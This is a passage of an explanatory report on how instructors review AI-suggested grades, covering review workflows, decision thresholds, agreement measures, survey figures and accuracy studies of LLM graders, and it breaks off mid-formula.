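# Instructor review of AI grading: how shared grading workflows work and where oversight fails

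## How an instructor and an AI share the work of grading

In AI-assisted grading, software proposes a score or a comment on a student's work, and an instructor accepts, changes or rejects it. The software is now usually a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can process an essay and write a response to it. Machine marking is older than LLMs. Pattern-recognition software has sped up grading in science and engineering courses for more than a decade, according to Hall (2026) in *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, a Chronicle of Higher Education report that the software vendor Watermark underwrote. LLMs expand what grading software can do because they can suggest written feedback as well as a grade.

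Educators use these tools in two settings. Formative assessment guides further learning, as when a teacher comments on a draft. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as helping learners understand the gap between their current and desired performance, and act on it. Summative assessment counts towards a grade or qualification and usually comes at the end of a unit, term or year. The same piece of work often serves both purposes. In December 2025, the Department for Education asked about summative assessment of 11- to 14-year-olds in *School and college voice*, its survey of schools in England. Among secondary leaders whose schools ran such assessment, 72% said the results counted towards end-of-year grades or levels. Among a small group of English and maths teachers, 93% said their departments also used the results to find gaps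 in pupils' understanding. The distinction matters for AI grading mainly because a wrong examination mark can stay on a student's record permanently, whereas a poor comment on a draft may lead to only one misguided revision.

### One essay from rubric to appeal

Suppose an instructor and an AI share the grading of a history essay that counts towards the course grade. The work starts before the student writes anything, when the instructor sets the rubric, the written list of criteria and points. This one awards one to six points for use of evidence and describes each level. The student normally sees it along with the assignment. An AI can help even at this stage. *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for grading project reports in which an LLM analyses the project requirements and suggests criteria, and the instructor selects and refines them.

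After the student submits the essay, the AI returns a suggested score and a reason. For example, it might suggest four out of six because the essay cites five sources without weighing them against each other. The instructor can see the essay, the score and the reason, but the student can't see the score or the reason yet. The AI has only what the software passes to it, typically the essay and the rubric, so it may lack context that the instructor has, such as how the class argued over those same sources in a seminar.

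The instructor now reads the essay, finds a paragraph that does set two of the sources against each other, and overrides the AI's score by changing the four to a five. If the instructor had accepted the four, it would have become the final grade. CoGrader's workflow has more steps. The instructor uses the AI's initial scores to help choose benchmark reports, the LLM evaluates every report again in comparison with those benchmarks, and the instructor edits the comments before the LLM compiles them into feedback. Chen and colleagues designed this process after interviewing six university instructors, who described skimming all the work, picking a few representative pieces, and adjusting early marks as they got a better sense of the class. In other workflows, the human grades first. In the machine-learning course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, teaching assistants graded each answer and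 only then, for a random share of submissions, saw an AI draft of the written feedback, which they could use, edit or ignore.

When the grade is released, the student sees the mark and the comments. Whether the student also learns that an AI helped produce them depends on what the institution discloses, because it may not be clear from the text. Students in the same course generally could not tell AI-assisted feedback from the rest.

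A student who thinks the mark is wrong may then appeal, where the rules allow it. Only the student can start an appeal, but the student has the least information, perhaps just the mark, the comments and the rubric. Whoever hears the appeal can learn more if the system kept the AI's suggested score, its reason and any override. Without that log, a score the instructor reached by careful reading looks the same as one the instructor accepted without checking. The law partly determines who is responsible for the mark.

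### When software should act

At several points in grading the essay, either the instructor or the AI could take the next step, and each built on the other's work. Interface researchers call this mixed-initiative. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a way to decide which party should act. At the time, some researchers favoured software agents that act for the user, and others favoured better tools for direct control. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, wanted to combine the two approaches. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook mail program. It estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want a calendar entry, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

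The choice follows from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user does want it, and *C* the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which puts the threshold at

*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

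The more harm an unwanted action would do, the surer the software must be that the user wants it. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting is higher then. The software can also ask first, which is usually less of a nuisance than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one. With this option there are two thresholds. The software does nothing when its certainty is below the lower one, asks when it is between them, and acts when it is above the higher one.

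Grading fits the scheme if *p* is the probability that the suggested score is the one the instructor would reach after careful reading. The values in this example are invented and measured in minutes of an instructor's time. Releasing a score without review saves four minutes if it is correct and loses sixty if it is wrong, counting the harm to the student. Showing the score and waiting for a decision saves three minutes if it is correct and loses one if it is wrong, because the instructor has to correct it. With these values, the software should show no score when *p* is below 0.25, suggest a score when *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.98, and release a score without review only when *p* is higher.

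The middle band is that wide only if the instructor catches the wrong suggestions. If the instructor misses half of them, a wrong suggestion leads to an average loss of 30.5 minutes, and the software should withhold suggestions unless *p* is at least 0.91. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, can therefore remove most of the reason for showing suggestions.

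The expected-utility rule is one of Horvitz's twelve principles. The others say that automation should add real value over doing the job by hand, allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, time its offers to the user's attention, and ask questions to settle important doubts. It should be easy to start and stop, limit the harm from wrong guesses, do less when unsure, and let the user refine the result. It should also behave courteously, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning from the user. Some of these principles apply to grading almost unchanged. When LookOut could not identify a day and time for a meeting, it showed the relevant week. Similarly, a grading tool that is unsure of a score could offer a range of four to five, or point to the passage in doubt.

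The analogy is imperfect because much of the harm from a bad guess in grading falls on a student, who isn't present when it is made. A LookOut user saw a bad guess at once and suffered the consequences, so Horvitz could sensibly let users set the utilities, or the thresholds themselves. But an instructor who tunes grading software to minimise their own annoyance will set *C* too low.

### Reviewing every score, some scores, or the system

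If the instructor decides on every score before release, as in CoGrader, carefully reading 200 essays at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, and the AI saves time only by making each decision or comment quicker. Some instructors spend the full time grading even when AI grades the same work. Hall reports that Panagiotis Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had three LLMs grade the transcripts of 36 students' oral examinations, while Ipeirotis and a teaching assistant also graded them.

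An instructor can instead read some of the essays and let the AI's score stand on the rest, a practice that researchers call routing. Reading 60 of the 200 takes five hours. The other 140 students receive a score that nobody has checked, so the value of routing depends on whether the AI's errors are among the 60.

When an instructor supervises the system as a whole, no one routinely looks at individual scores. The instructor tests the AI on essays with known marks, watches the distribution of scores, regrades a random audit sample, and can switch the system off. Regrading 20 essays takes under two hours and may reveal that the AI is half a point too harsh on average, but the sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including any particular essay the AI misread.

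"Human in the loop" is a loose label for these arrangements. In a foreword to Hall's report, a Watermark executive promises a human-in-the-loop approach in which educators and administrators always keep final oversight and control. A product could fit that description even if no one read most of the essays. Requiring instructors to review every score doesn't determine how closely they review each one either. An instructor who clicks through 200 suggested scores in 20 minutes spends an average of six seconds on each.

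### Measuring agreement between two graders

To judge an AI grader, an instructor needs a measure of how well its scores match a person's. The share of identical marks is the obvious one, but it treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Researchers on automated scoring therefore often report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can fall below 0. The formula is

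QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

where disagreement is the sum of the squared gaps between the two graders' marks. Here are ten essays on a six-point scale, with marks from an instructor and two imaginary AI models.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
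| Model A | 1 | 2 | **3** | 3 | **4** | 4 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | **5** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Model A marks three essays one point higher than the instructor does, so its observed disagreement is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. Model B marks one essay three points higher, which gives 3² = 9. The chance term is the sum of the squared gaps over all 100 pairings of an instructor's mark with a model's mark (450), divided by the number of essays (10). It is 45 for both models because they give the same set of marks in a different order. Model A's QWK is therefore 1 − 3/45, or 0.93, and Model B's is 1 − 9/45, or 0.80. Model A has the higher QWK even though it matches the instructor on seven essays and Model B matches on nine.

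QWK also depends on how widely the marks spread. Suppose the instructor had given five 3s and five 4s, and a model had raised two of the 3s and one of the 4s by a point. The observed disagreement is again 3, but the chance term shrinks to 7 and QWK drops to 0.57. This makes QWK values hard to compare across classes or examinations. Squaring also removes the sign of each difference, so QWK does not indicate whether a model is too harsh or too generous.

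### How many educators use AI to grade

Teachers use AI widely, but far less for grading than for preparing lessons. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 US public school teachers, found that 60% had used AI for work during the 2024–25 school year. Only 16% used it at least monthly to grade or give feedback, while 37% used it that often to prepare to teach. The overall share has since held steady, at 59% in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026). Internationally, the OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that about one in three lower secondary teachers surveyed in 2024 had used AI, and that 26% of those users, or roughly 9% of all teachers, had assessed or graded work with it.

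Survey estimates of how many teachers use AI for marking depend heavily on the wording of the question. In England the Department for Education found that 34% of secondary teachers who used generative AI, or just over a quarter of all secondary teachers, used it for "assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback". Two months later the National Education Union asked its members about marking alone in its *State of education* survey, and 10% of secondary teachers said they used AI for it, up from 6% a year earlier. The two samples differ, but the Department's broader category probably accounts for much of the gap. The union's figure is the better guide to how many teachers let an AI propose marks.

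University figures are similar. *The AI Challenge* (2026), by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities, reports a survey of 1,057 US faculty members in late 2025. Two per cent used AI a lot to grade and 9% used it a little; for feedback on papers and projects, the shares were 5% and 14%. When asked about a colleague who grades essays with AI, 71% called it cheating. The sample was not scientific, so these figures describe only the respondents. They are still far below the figure for general use. More than half of US faculty use AI at least weekly, according to a spring 2026 survey by the consultancy Tyton Partners, summarised by the higher-education network Every Learner Everywhere. Hall expects AI grading to grow as universities' existing course software adds it.

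Surveys of this sort measure how many people use AI, but not how much of the task they hand over. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined that question by analysing about 74,000 conversations from May and June of that year. The conversations came from accounts with university email addresses and were filtered for educators' tasks. Seven per cent concerned assessing students. Anthropic classed 48.9% of the grading-related conversations as automation, meaning that the user delegated the task to Claude outright instead of working through it jointly. The share was under a quarter for teaching and making class materials. Yet the 22 Northeastern University faculty members whom Anthropic surveyed, all early adopters, rated grading as the task AI did worst.

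The 48.9% figure does not show how often professors adopted the AI's grade without review. A professor who pastes in an essay and receives a grade may then read the essay carefully or copy the grade straight into the record, and the conversation would look the same. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how much these outputs influenced final grades. The filter also captured only about 1.5% of conversations from university addresses, and it excluded schoolteachers.

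Few schools tell teachers which level of review to apply. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026. In the survey, 58% said they received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had received guidance, 36% said it encouraged the practice, 10% said it discouraged it, and 54% said it did neither.

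## The errors in AI scores that review has to catch

An instructor who reads one essay closely can catch some errors in its AI score, such as credit for an argument the student never made. But the instructor cannot tell from that essay whether the AI marks the whole class three points too low, or gives weak and strong essays nearly the same mark. Calling any score wrong requires a standard, usually a human grader's mark, which is itself uncertain.

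### How far human graders disagree

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human graders differ on two computer-science exams. Two people independently graded every script. On a 35-point computer-vision exam taken by 570 students, their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. On a machine-learning exam worth about 65 points and taken by 1,038 students, the average gap was 5.13 points. The vision exam's graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and the average gap within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points.

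Human marks can also depend on the order in which scripts are graded. *Differences between human and AI scoring* (Li, Xiao and Mao, 2026) cites earlier research on primacy effects, in which graders give too much weight to what they see first, and on gradual drift in how graders interpret a rubric.

An AI's error should therefore be compared with the gap between two human graders. If the AI is off by three points out of 35, a second instructor would differ from the first by nearly as much. The comparison needs adjusting when researchers measure the AI against the average of two graders, as they often do, because an average is steadier than either grader alone. Suppose each grader's mark is the true mark plus an independent random error with variance σ². The gap between two graders has variance 2σ². The gap between a third, equally good grader and the average of those two has variance σ² +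 σ²/2, or 1.5σ², so it is typically √(1.5/2), or about 87%, as large as the gap between two graders. On the vision exam, then, an AI exactly as good as a human grader should land about 2.26 points from the average, and even a perfect one would be about 1.3 points away.

### Current accuracy on exams and essays

By this standard, some models now grade structured exam answers at least as well as people do. The table gives the average error in points that Habibullah and colleagues reported in September 2026. They prompted the models to grade either as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant (the neutral prompt) or as a harsh one, with partial credit restricted (the strict prompt).

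| Grader | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, strict | Machine-learning exam, neutral | Machine-learning exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, against each other | 2.61 | – | 5.13 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |

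Gemini 3 Flash had the best result on the vision exam, 1.64. When Habibullah and colleagues treated each AI as the exam's third grader, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than a human grader, GPT-5.5 did about as well, and Claude Opus 5 did worse. All of them had a lot of help from the prompt, which contained the rubric, a reference solution and a breakdown of every item that could earn points.

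Results in mathematics are weaker. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, July 2026) tested six versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on about 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions. Even the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a generous prompt, gave totals that differed from the human totals by 8 points on average.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, February 2026) compared how graduate teaching assistants, undergraduate teaching assistants and OpenAI's o3-mini graded 30 submissions to a five-part proof problem. The two groups of assistants chose the same rubric item for solution quality 87% of the time. The AI matched the graduates 67% of the time and the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of submissions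 and with the AI on 33%. But o3-mini is considerably older than the other models discussed here, so the gap may partly reflect the model rather than the task.

GPT-5.1 came closer to matching human graders on short handwritten mathematics answers. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, March 2026) reported QWK between 0.70 and 0.96 for two people grading by hand, depending on the question, and between 0.50 and 0.91 for a person and the AI. The second range probably overstates the AI's agreement with people, because those graders could see its suggested score while they worked.

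Essays are even harder for AI to grade. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares AI marks with the official marks on 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that funded the project, announced the report on 29 May. A combined mark from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The average gaps between the combined and human marks were 5.2, 5.2 and 8.3 marks out of 100, respectively.

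Agreement on degree class is a strict test. Most classes are ten marks wide, so any two markers who differ by five marks will assign different classes about half the time. OpRaise judged Cambridge's QWK of 0.61 to be close to the level expected between two human markers. The values at Nottingham (0.42) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.33) were lower.

### Errors that appear only across many scripts

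The simplest error of this kind is a constant shift, where the AI marks everyone too high or too low. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, prompting each model in four ways. The human average was 66.1. Six of the eight AI averages were significantly higher, by up to 7.3 marks, one was about the same, and one was 3.6 marks lower.

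The Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* fairly describes the average result, but whether the AI marked higher or lower depended on the set-up. GPT-5.1 Instant was the harsh marker when it received only the rubric and an essay, but became the most generous when the researchers gave it the essays one after another in the same chat. Kay and colleagues suspect that its marking grew more generous as the chat went on, though they did not test for an order effect. If they are right, an AI avoids the order effects of human marking only when it scores each essay in a new chat.

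Small changes to the instructions can also shift every score. The strict prompt on the vision exam included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With that prompt, 14 of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were off by an average of at least 8 points out of 35. Three of them gave almost everyone zero. On the machine-learning exam, the same prompt made seven of the 17 more accurate because it offset their overly generous marking. Instructors therefore need to check an AI's grading again after changing the exam or the prompt.

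A shift in scores is easy to correct once someone has measured it. On the vision exam, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had an average error of 7.49 points with the neutral prompt, and its marks averaged 7.35 points too low, so nearly all of its error was in one direction. Adding seven points to every score would remove much of it. But correcting the average does not guarantee a better ranking of students. When Sapkota and Murshed switched Gemini 3.1 Pro from a strict prompt to a generous one, its average error on the exam total fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34.

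Bunching, where AI marks crowd towards the middle of the scale, is harder to correct. Both UK essay studies found it. In the bioscience study, the statistical model predicted that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. In the psychology study, individual AI models' marks had 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks. OpRaise tried prompts that described the expected distribution of marks and told the model to avoid the middle, but the best-performing prompts still produced bunching.

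Some of the gap between AI and human marks at the extremes would appear with any second marker. A person who gives an essay a high mark, such as 80, is more likely to have been generous than harsh, so a colleague would on average give it less. But two people with similar marking habits would still spread their marks equally widely, and the AI's marks are less spread out. The students who wrote the best essays lose the most. Those who wrote the weakest may pass, or miss a warning that they need help. The class average won't reveal these errors if those at the two ends cancel out.

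Having the same AI grade an essay again does not expose bias in its score, because it usually gives the same mark. When OpRaise rescored 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The three models also agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers. A second AI is therefore a weak check on the first, because it is likely to share its bias.

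AI marks also follow surface features of the writing. In the psychology essays, they rose with length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and the use of connecting words, while human marks had almost no relationship with these features. The effects were small, and a reviewer could not detect them in one script, because a long, fluent essay with a high mark may simply be good. Reviewers can see the pattern only by comparing AI and human marks across many essays.

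In this way, an AI could treat groups of students differently without knowing anything about the students. For example, students who write in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary to make an equally good argument. OpRaise warns that some groups may be affected more than others and that universities should check their duties under the UK Equality Act, but it did not measure the size of any such difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI scores for lower-proficiency learners of English were 0.39 standard deviations below human scores, but the uncertainty range included no difference.

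An AI that is told a student's race or gender could also respond to the label itself. One can test for this directly by submitting the same script several times with only the label changed, then comparing the scores and comments. A reviewer who sees only one version can't make that comparison, and a comment that praises effort and corrects spelling looks reasonable unless the reviewer knows that the same essay received advice about its argument under another label. Removing the label prevents this error, but not one that comes from the writing. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 only cropped images of the answers, with all identifying details removed.

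### Errors that a single script can reveal

A careful reader can often catch cases where the AI has misread the rubric. In an early version of the handwritten mathematics tests, the marking instructions gave four points out of ten for "factoring correctly". GPT-5.1 awarded the points for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. It could also give full credit when an intermediate line resembled the final answer.

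In the proof-based course, the AI tended to grade too harshly. It often found a real mistake but chose a lower rubric level than the teaching assistants did, because it treated the mistake as major and they considered it minor. It deducted points for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for a method that differed from the instructor's. When Mahinpei and colleagues looked at disagreements between the teaching assistants, they often found that one of them had missed an error, so the AI's criticism is worth reading even when its score is wrong. A reviewer needs to know the course as well as the rubric, because the AI's explanation may sound correct to someone who doesn't know which shortcuts the class was taught.

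Invented content is rarer but can do more damage. GPT-5.1 sometimes hallucinated content with no basis in the student's answer. In about 3% of comparisons between a person and the AI, the gap in scores was larger than any that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues saw between two people, which would be about six answers in a batch of 200. The researchers scored each answer five times in the hope that disagreement between runs would flag the bad scores. They found no level of disagreement that did so reliably, so the AI's own uncertainty is at best a partial warning of error.

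Content can also go missing before the AI scores anything. In the discrete mathematics study, Gemini sometimes failed to find the file of student answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave unacceptable results until the researchers split the file into three. A dropped page is less obvious than a complete failure because the AI can still return a score and a fluent reason for it, so the reviewer has to compare that reason with the original script.

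Sometimes the AI's score contradicts its explanation. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two open-weight models that had given many zeros under the strict prompt. In 20% of the zero-scored submissions from one model and 43% from the other, the explanation listed partial credit that the score left out. A reviewer can spot this in a few seconds if the screen shows the explanation next to the score.

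A reviewer who checks only the total can miss errors in the marks for individual criteria. In the bioscience study, errors on different criteria partly cancelled out in the total. The AI's overall marks for single essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, while its marks for organisation ranged from 37 below to 40 above. A student who uses the criterion marks to decide what to work on would be misled even if the final grade were right.

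### Why studies report such different accuracy

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Agreement between AI and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many values fell below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. QWK also varied widely within some studies, in one case from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays.

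Much of this evidence is about old models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, and GPT-4 usually did better. Agreement also tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and example essays, and when researchers used standard public collections of essays instead of ordinary classroom work. The range is wider still because some researchers published only their best result, while others gave an average or every result. The synthesis could not separate these influences because the studies differed in too many ways.

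The April 2026 meta-analysis compared average AI and human scores across 21 studies of English writing and speaking tests, published between 2007 and 2025. AI scores were 0.14 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. That average is almost useless as a guide to any particular AI, because nearly all of the variation between studies (99.95%) reflected real differences in their results rather than chance. An AI that is far too generous and another that is far too harsh can average out to almost no difference. Comparing averages also cannot detect bunching or large errors on individual scripts.

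For LLMs alone, the meta-analysis found scores 1.14 standard deviations below human ones, the opposite of the result for the bioscience essays. That figure comes from only five comparisons, and two of them have identical means, standard deviations and sample sizes, so the same data may have been counted twice. The prompts, models and tasks also differed from those in the bioscience study. Neither result supports a general rule that AI marks higher or lower than humans do.

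Human marks also vary. If graders are inconsistent, even an excellent AI will agree with them poorly. The bioscience study had one marker per essay, so its results don't show how much of each gap came from the AI and how much from that marker. Two people graded every script in the computer-science study, which made it possible to separate the two. A university needs the same kind of evidence to know how an AI will perform on its own courses. OpRaise recommends testing the specific AI on local assignments before using it, and monitoring it afterwards.

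## Who judges first, the AI or the instructor

Instructors and AI models both misjudge essays, often in different ways. The order in which they grade affects whether one can correct the other's errors.

Suppose an instructor working alone would give an essay 74 out of 100, and an AI gives it 62. In AI-first marking, the instructor sees the 62, reads the essay and settles on a grade, perhaps 68. In instructor-first marking, the instructor records the 74, then sees the 62 and may revise. In independent marking, neither has access to the other's mark. The grade is the average if the marks are close; otherwise, another person decides. In AI checking, the instructor finishes marking the whole class, and the AI's marks are used only to pick out essays for re-marking. The 74 stands unless a gap of 12 is unusual for that class.

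The table compares the four orders for 200 essays that take five minutes each to read.

| Order of work | What the final grade uses | Human time | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's score, and a human reading that the score may have influenced | Up to 17 hours, less if the instructor skims | AI errors that the instructor accepts |
| Instructor first | An unaided human mark, then the AI's score | 17 hours, plus time to reconsider | Human errors that the instructor declines to revise, and good marks changed for the worse |
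| Independent | Two separate marks, and a third person's decision if the gap is large | 17 hours, plus five minutes for each large gap | Errors that both make, and errors too small to cause a large gap |
| AI checking | The human mark, and a second human mark for outliers | 17 hours, plus about 50 minutes if the AI flags ten essays | Human errors that the AI shares, and constant harshness or generosity |

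AI-first marking is the only order that can save a lone instructor much time, because the others all begin with a full human reading. Independent marking saves time when the AI replaces a second human marker.

### How far the AI's score pulls the grade

The weight on the AI's score measures how far a reviewer moves towards the AI:

weight = (final grade − own first mark) / (AI's score − own first mark).

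If a reviewer's own mark is 74, the AI's score is 62 and the final grade is 68, the weight is (68 − 74)/(62 − 74), or 0.5. A reviewer who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its score has a weight of 1. The formula has no value when the two marks are equal, because the denominator is zero, and it is erratic when they are nearly equal. For example, a reviewer who starts at 70, sees an AI score of 71 and settles on 72 has a weight of 2. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applied the measure to numerical estimates in pathology. It excluded cases with a zero denominator and found an average weight of 0.51. Time pressure appeared to increase the AI's influence.

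A weight of 0.5 is reasonable when the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, because the midpoint is then the best estimate available. It is a problem when the reviewer gives bad AI scores at least as much weight as good ones. Different habits can also produce the same average of 0.5. A reviewer who adopts half of the AI's scores outright and ignores the rest has the same average as one who always chooses the midpoint.

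In AI-first marking, nobody can directly calculate how much weight the instructor gave the AI's score, because the instructor never chooses a mark before seeing it. If the AI suggests 62 and the instructor gives 68, the instructor might otherwise have given 74 (a weight of 0.5) or might have given 68 anyway (a weight of 0). Asking the instructor afterwards does not settle it, because they have already seen the 62.

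Researchers can still estimate how much the AI's score moves grades on average by assigning graders at random. Suppose graders without AI give the essay 74 on average, and similar graders who see a score of 62 give it 68. The grade has moved six of the twelve points toward the AI's score, so the average weight is 0.5. Researchers can also vary the AI's score. If graders who see 62 average 68, and graders who see 72 average 73, a ten-point change in the AI's score has moved the grade by five points, again a weight of 0.5. AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a trial that uses both methods. Schoolteachers grade short, realistic examples with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a reason, and the researchers vary the accuracy of some suggestions. Random assignment can also test the effect of the AI label. Monash Business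 School's *AI blind spot* reports such an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed an AI had made it.

These methods estimate how much the AI influences a group of graders, but not how much it changes any one grade. A university that uses AI-first marking therefore can't tell from its own records which students' grades the AI has shifted.

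### When the instructor marks first

An instructor who records a mark before seeing the AI's score makes that first judgement without the AI's influence, but may also be more likely to ignore its good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders in veterinary radiology. Nineteen radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output along with each image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

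When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output immediately reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the output immediately were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, those accuracy gaps could be due to chance. The clearer result is that those who diagnosed first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI, although the AI alone was more accurate overall than either group.

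Diagnosing first did not take longer, with a median time of 139 seconds per image compared with 152 for the other group. That may not be true of grading, because an instructor who sees a plausible score first can skim the essay.

Essay graders were more willing to revise their marks in an early experiment by Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*. The graders were ten university students who planned to become teachers but had never graded, and five English teachers with 8 to 20 years' experience. They first marked 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students on a 20-point scale, without the AI's help. They then saw the AI's scores for each essay overall and for its content, language and structure, along with its confidence in those scores and its explanations, and could change their own marks. The AI was a version of the open-weight model Llama 3 that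 the researchers had trained further on essays from the same exams.

| Grader | QWK alone | QWK after seeing the AI's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ten novices (average) | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five experts (average) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI | 0.73 | – |

Only the novices' improvement was statistically significant. Even with the AI's help, their marks agreed less closely with the reference scores than the AI's own marks did, so the AI alone would have been the better choice if agreement were the only goal. Experts using the AI did better than the AI alone, but five people are too few to show that the advantage is real.

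The experiment probably overstates the benefit of seeing the AI's scores. No group took a second look at the essays without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The AI was also trained on marks that experienced teachers gave in the same exams, so graders who moved towards its scores were moving towards the habits of the teachers who had set the standard. The experts reported that the AI made them more efficient, but they had graded every essay in full before they saw its output.

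The most useful result is that people helped most on the essays where the AI had low confidence. On those essays, the experts reached a QWK of 0.68 and the novices 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the part of the AI system that handles such essays.

### Whether a pair beats its better member

A reviewer who improves with AI may still do worse than the AI alone, as the novices did. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this pattern in 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

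The pair beat both members when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design. In classifying images of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

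If this holds for grading, the value of an instructor's review depends on the assignment. On structured computer-science exams, where some models now grade at least as well as a second person, the instructor's changes might make the AI's marks less accurate on average. On essays, where AI marks bunch in the middle, an instructor is more likely to improve them. A department would need a local test to find out which grader is better before it could act on this. Another reason to involve a person, besides accuracy, is that software cannot answer for a grade the way a person can.

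The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, nearly all of them new. Pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), though the second figure rests on only 171 comparisons. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

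Pairs in the 2026 analysis did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. In grading, the AI might count spelling errors while the instructor judges the argument. The finding is a correlation across studies, so dividing the work may not have caused the better results. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but accompanied larger gains over humans alone in the 2026 analysis.

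In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses are therefore mainly evidence about using AI as an adviser, and they don't show whether a human and an AI do better when they judge separately.

### Why independent marks are worth more

Averaging two marks helps because one grader's error can offset the other's. Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of each grader's errors, and *r* the correlation between the two graders' errors. The variance of the average is

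(*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²) / 4 = *s*²(1 + *r*) / 2,

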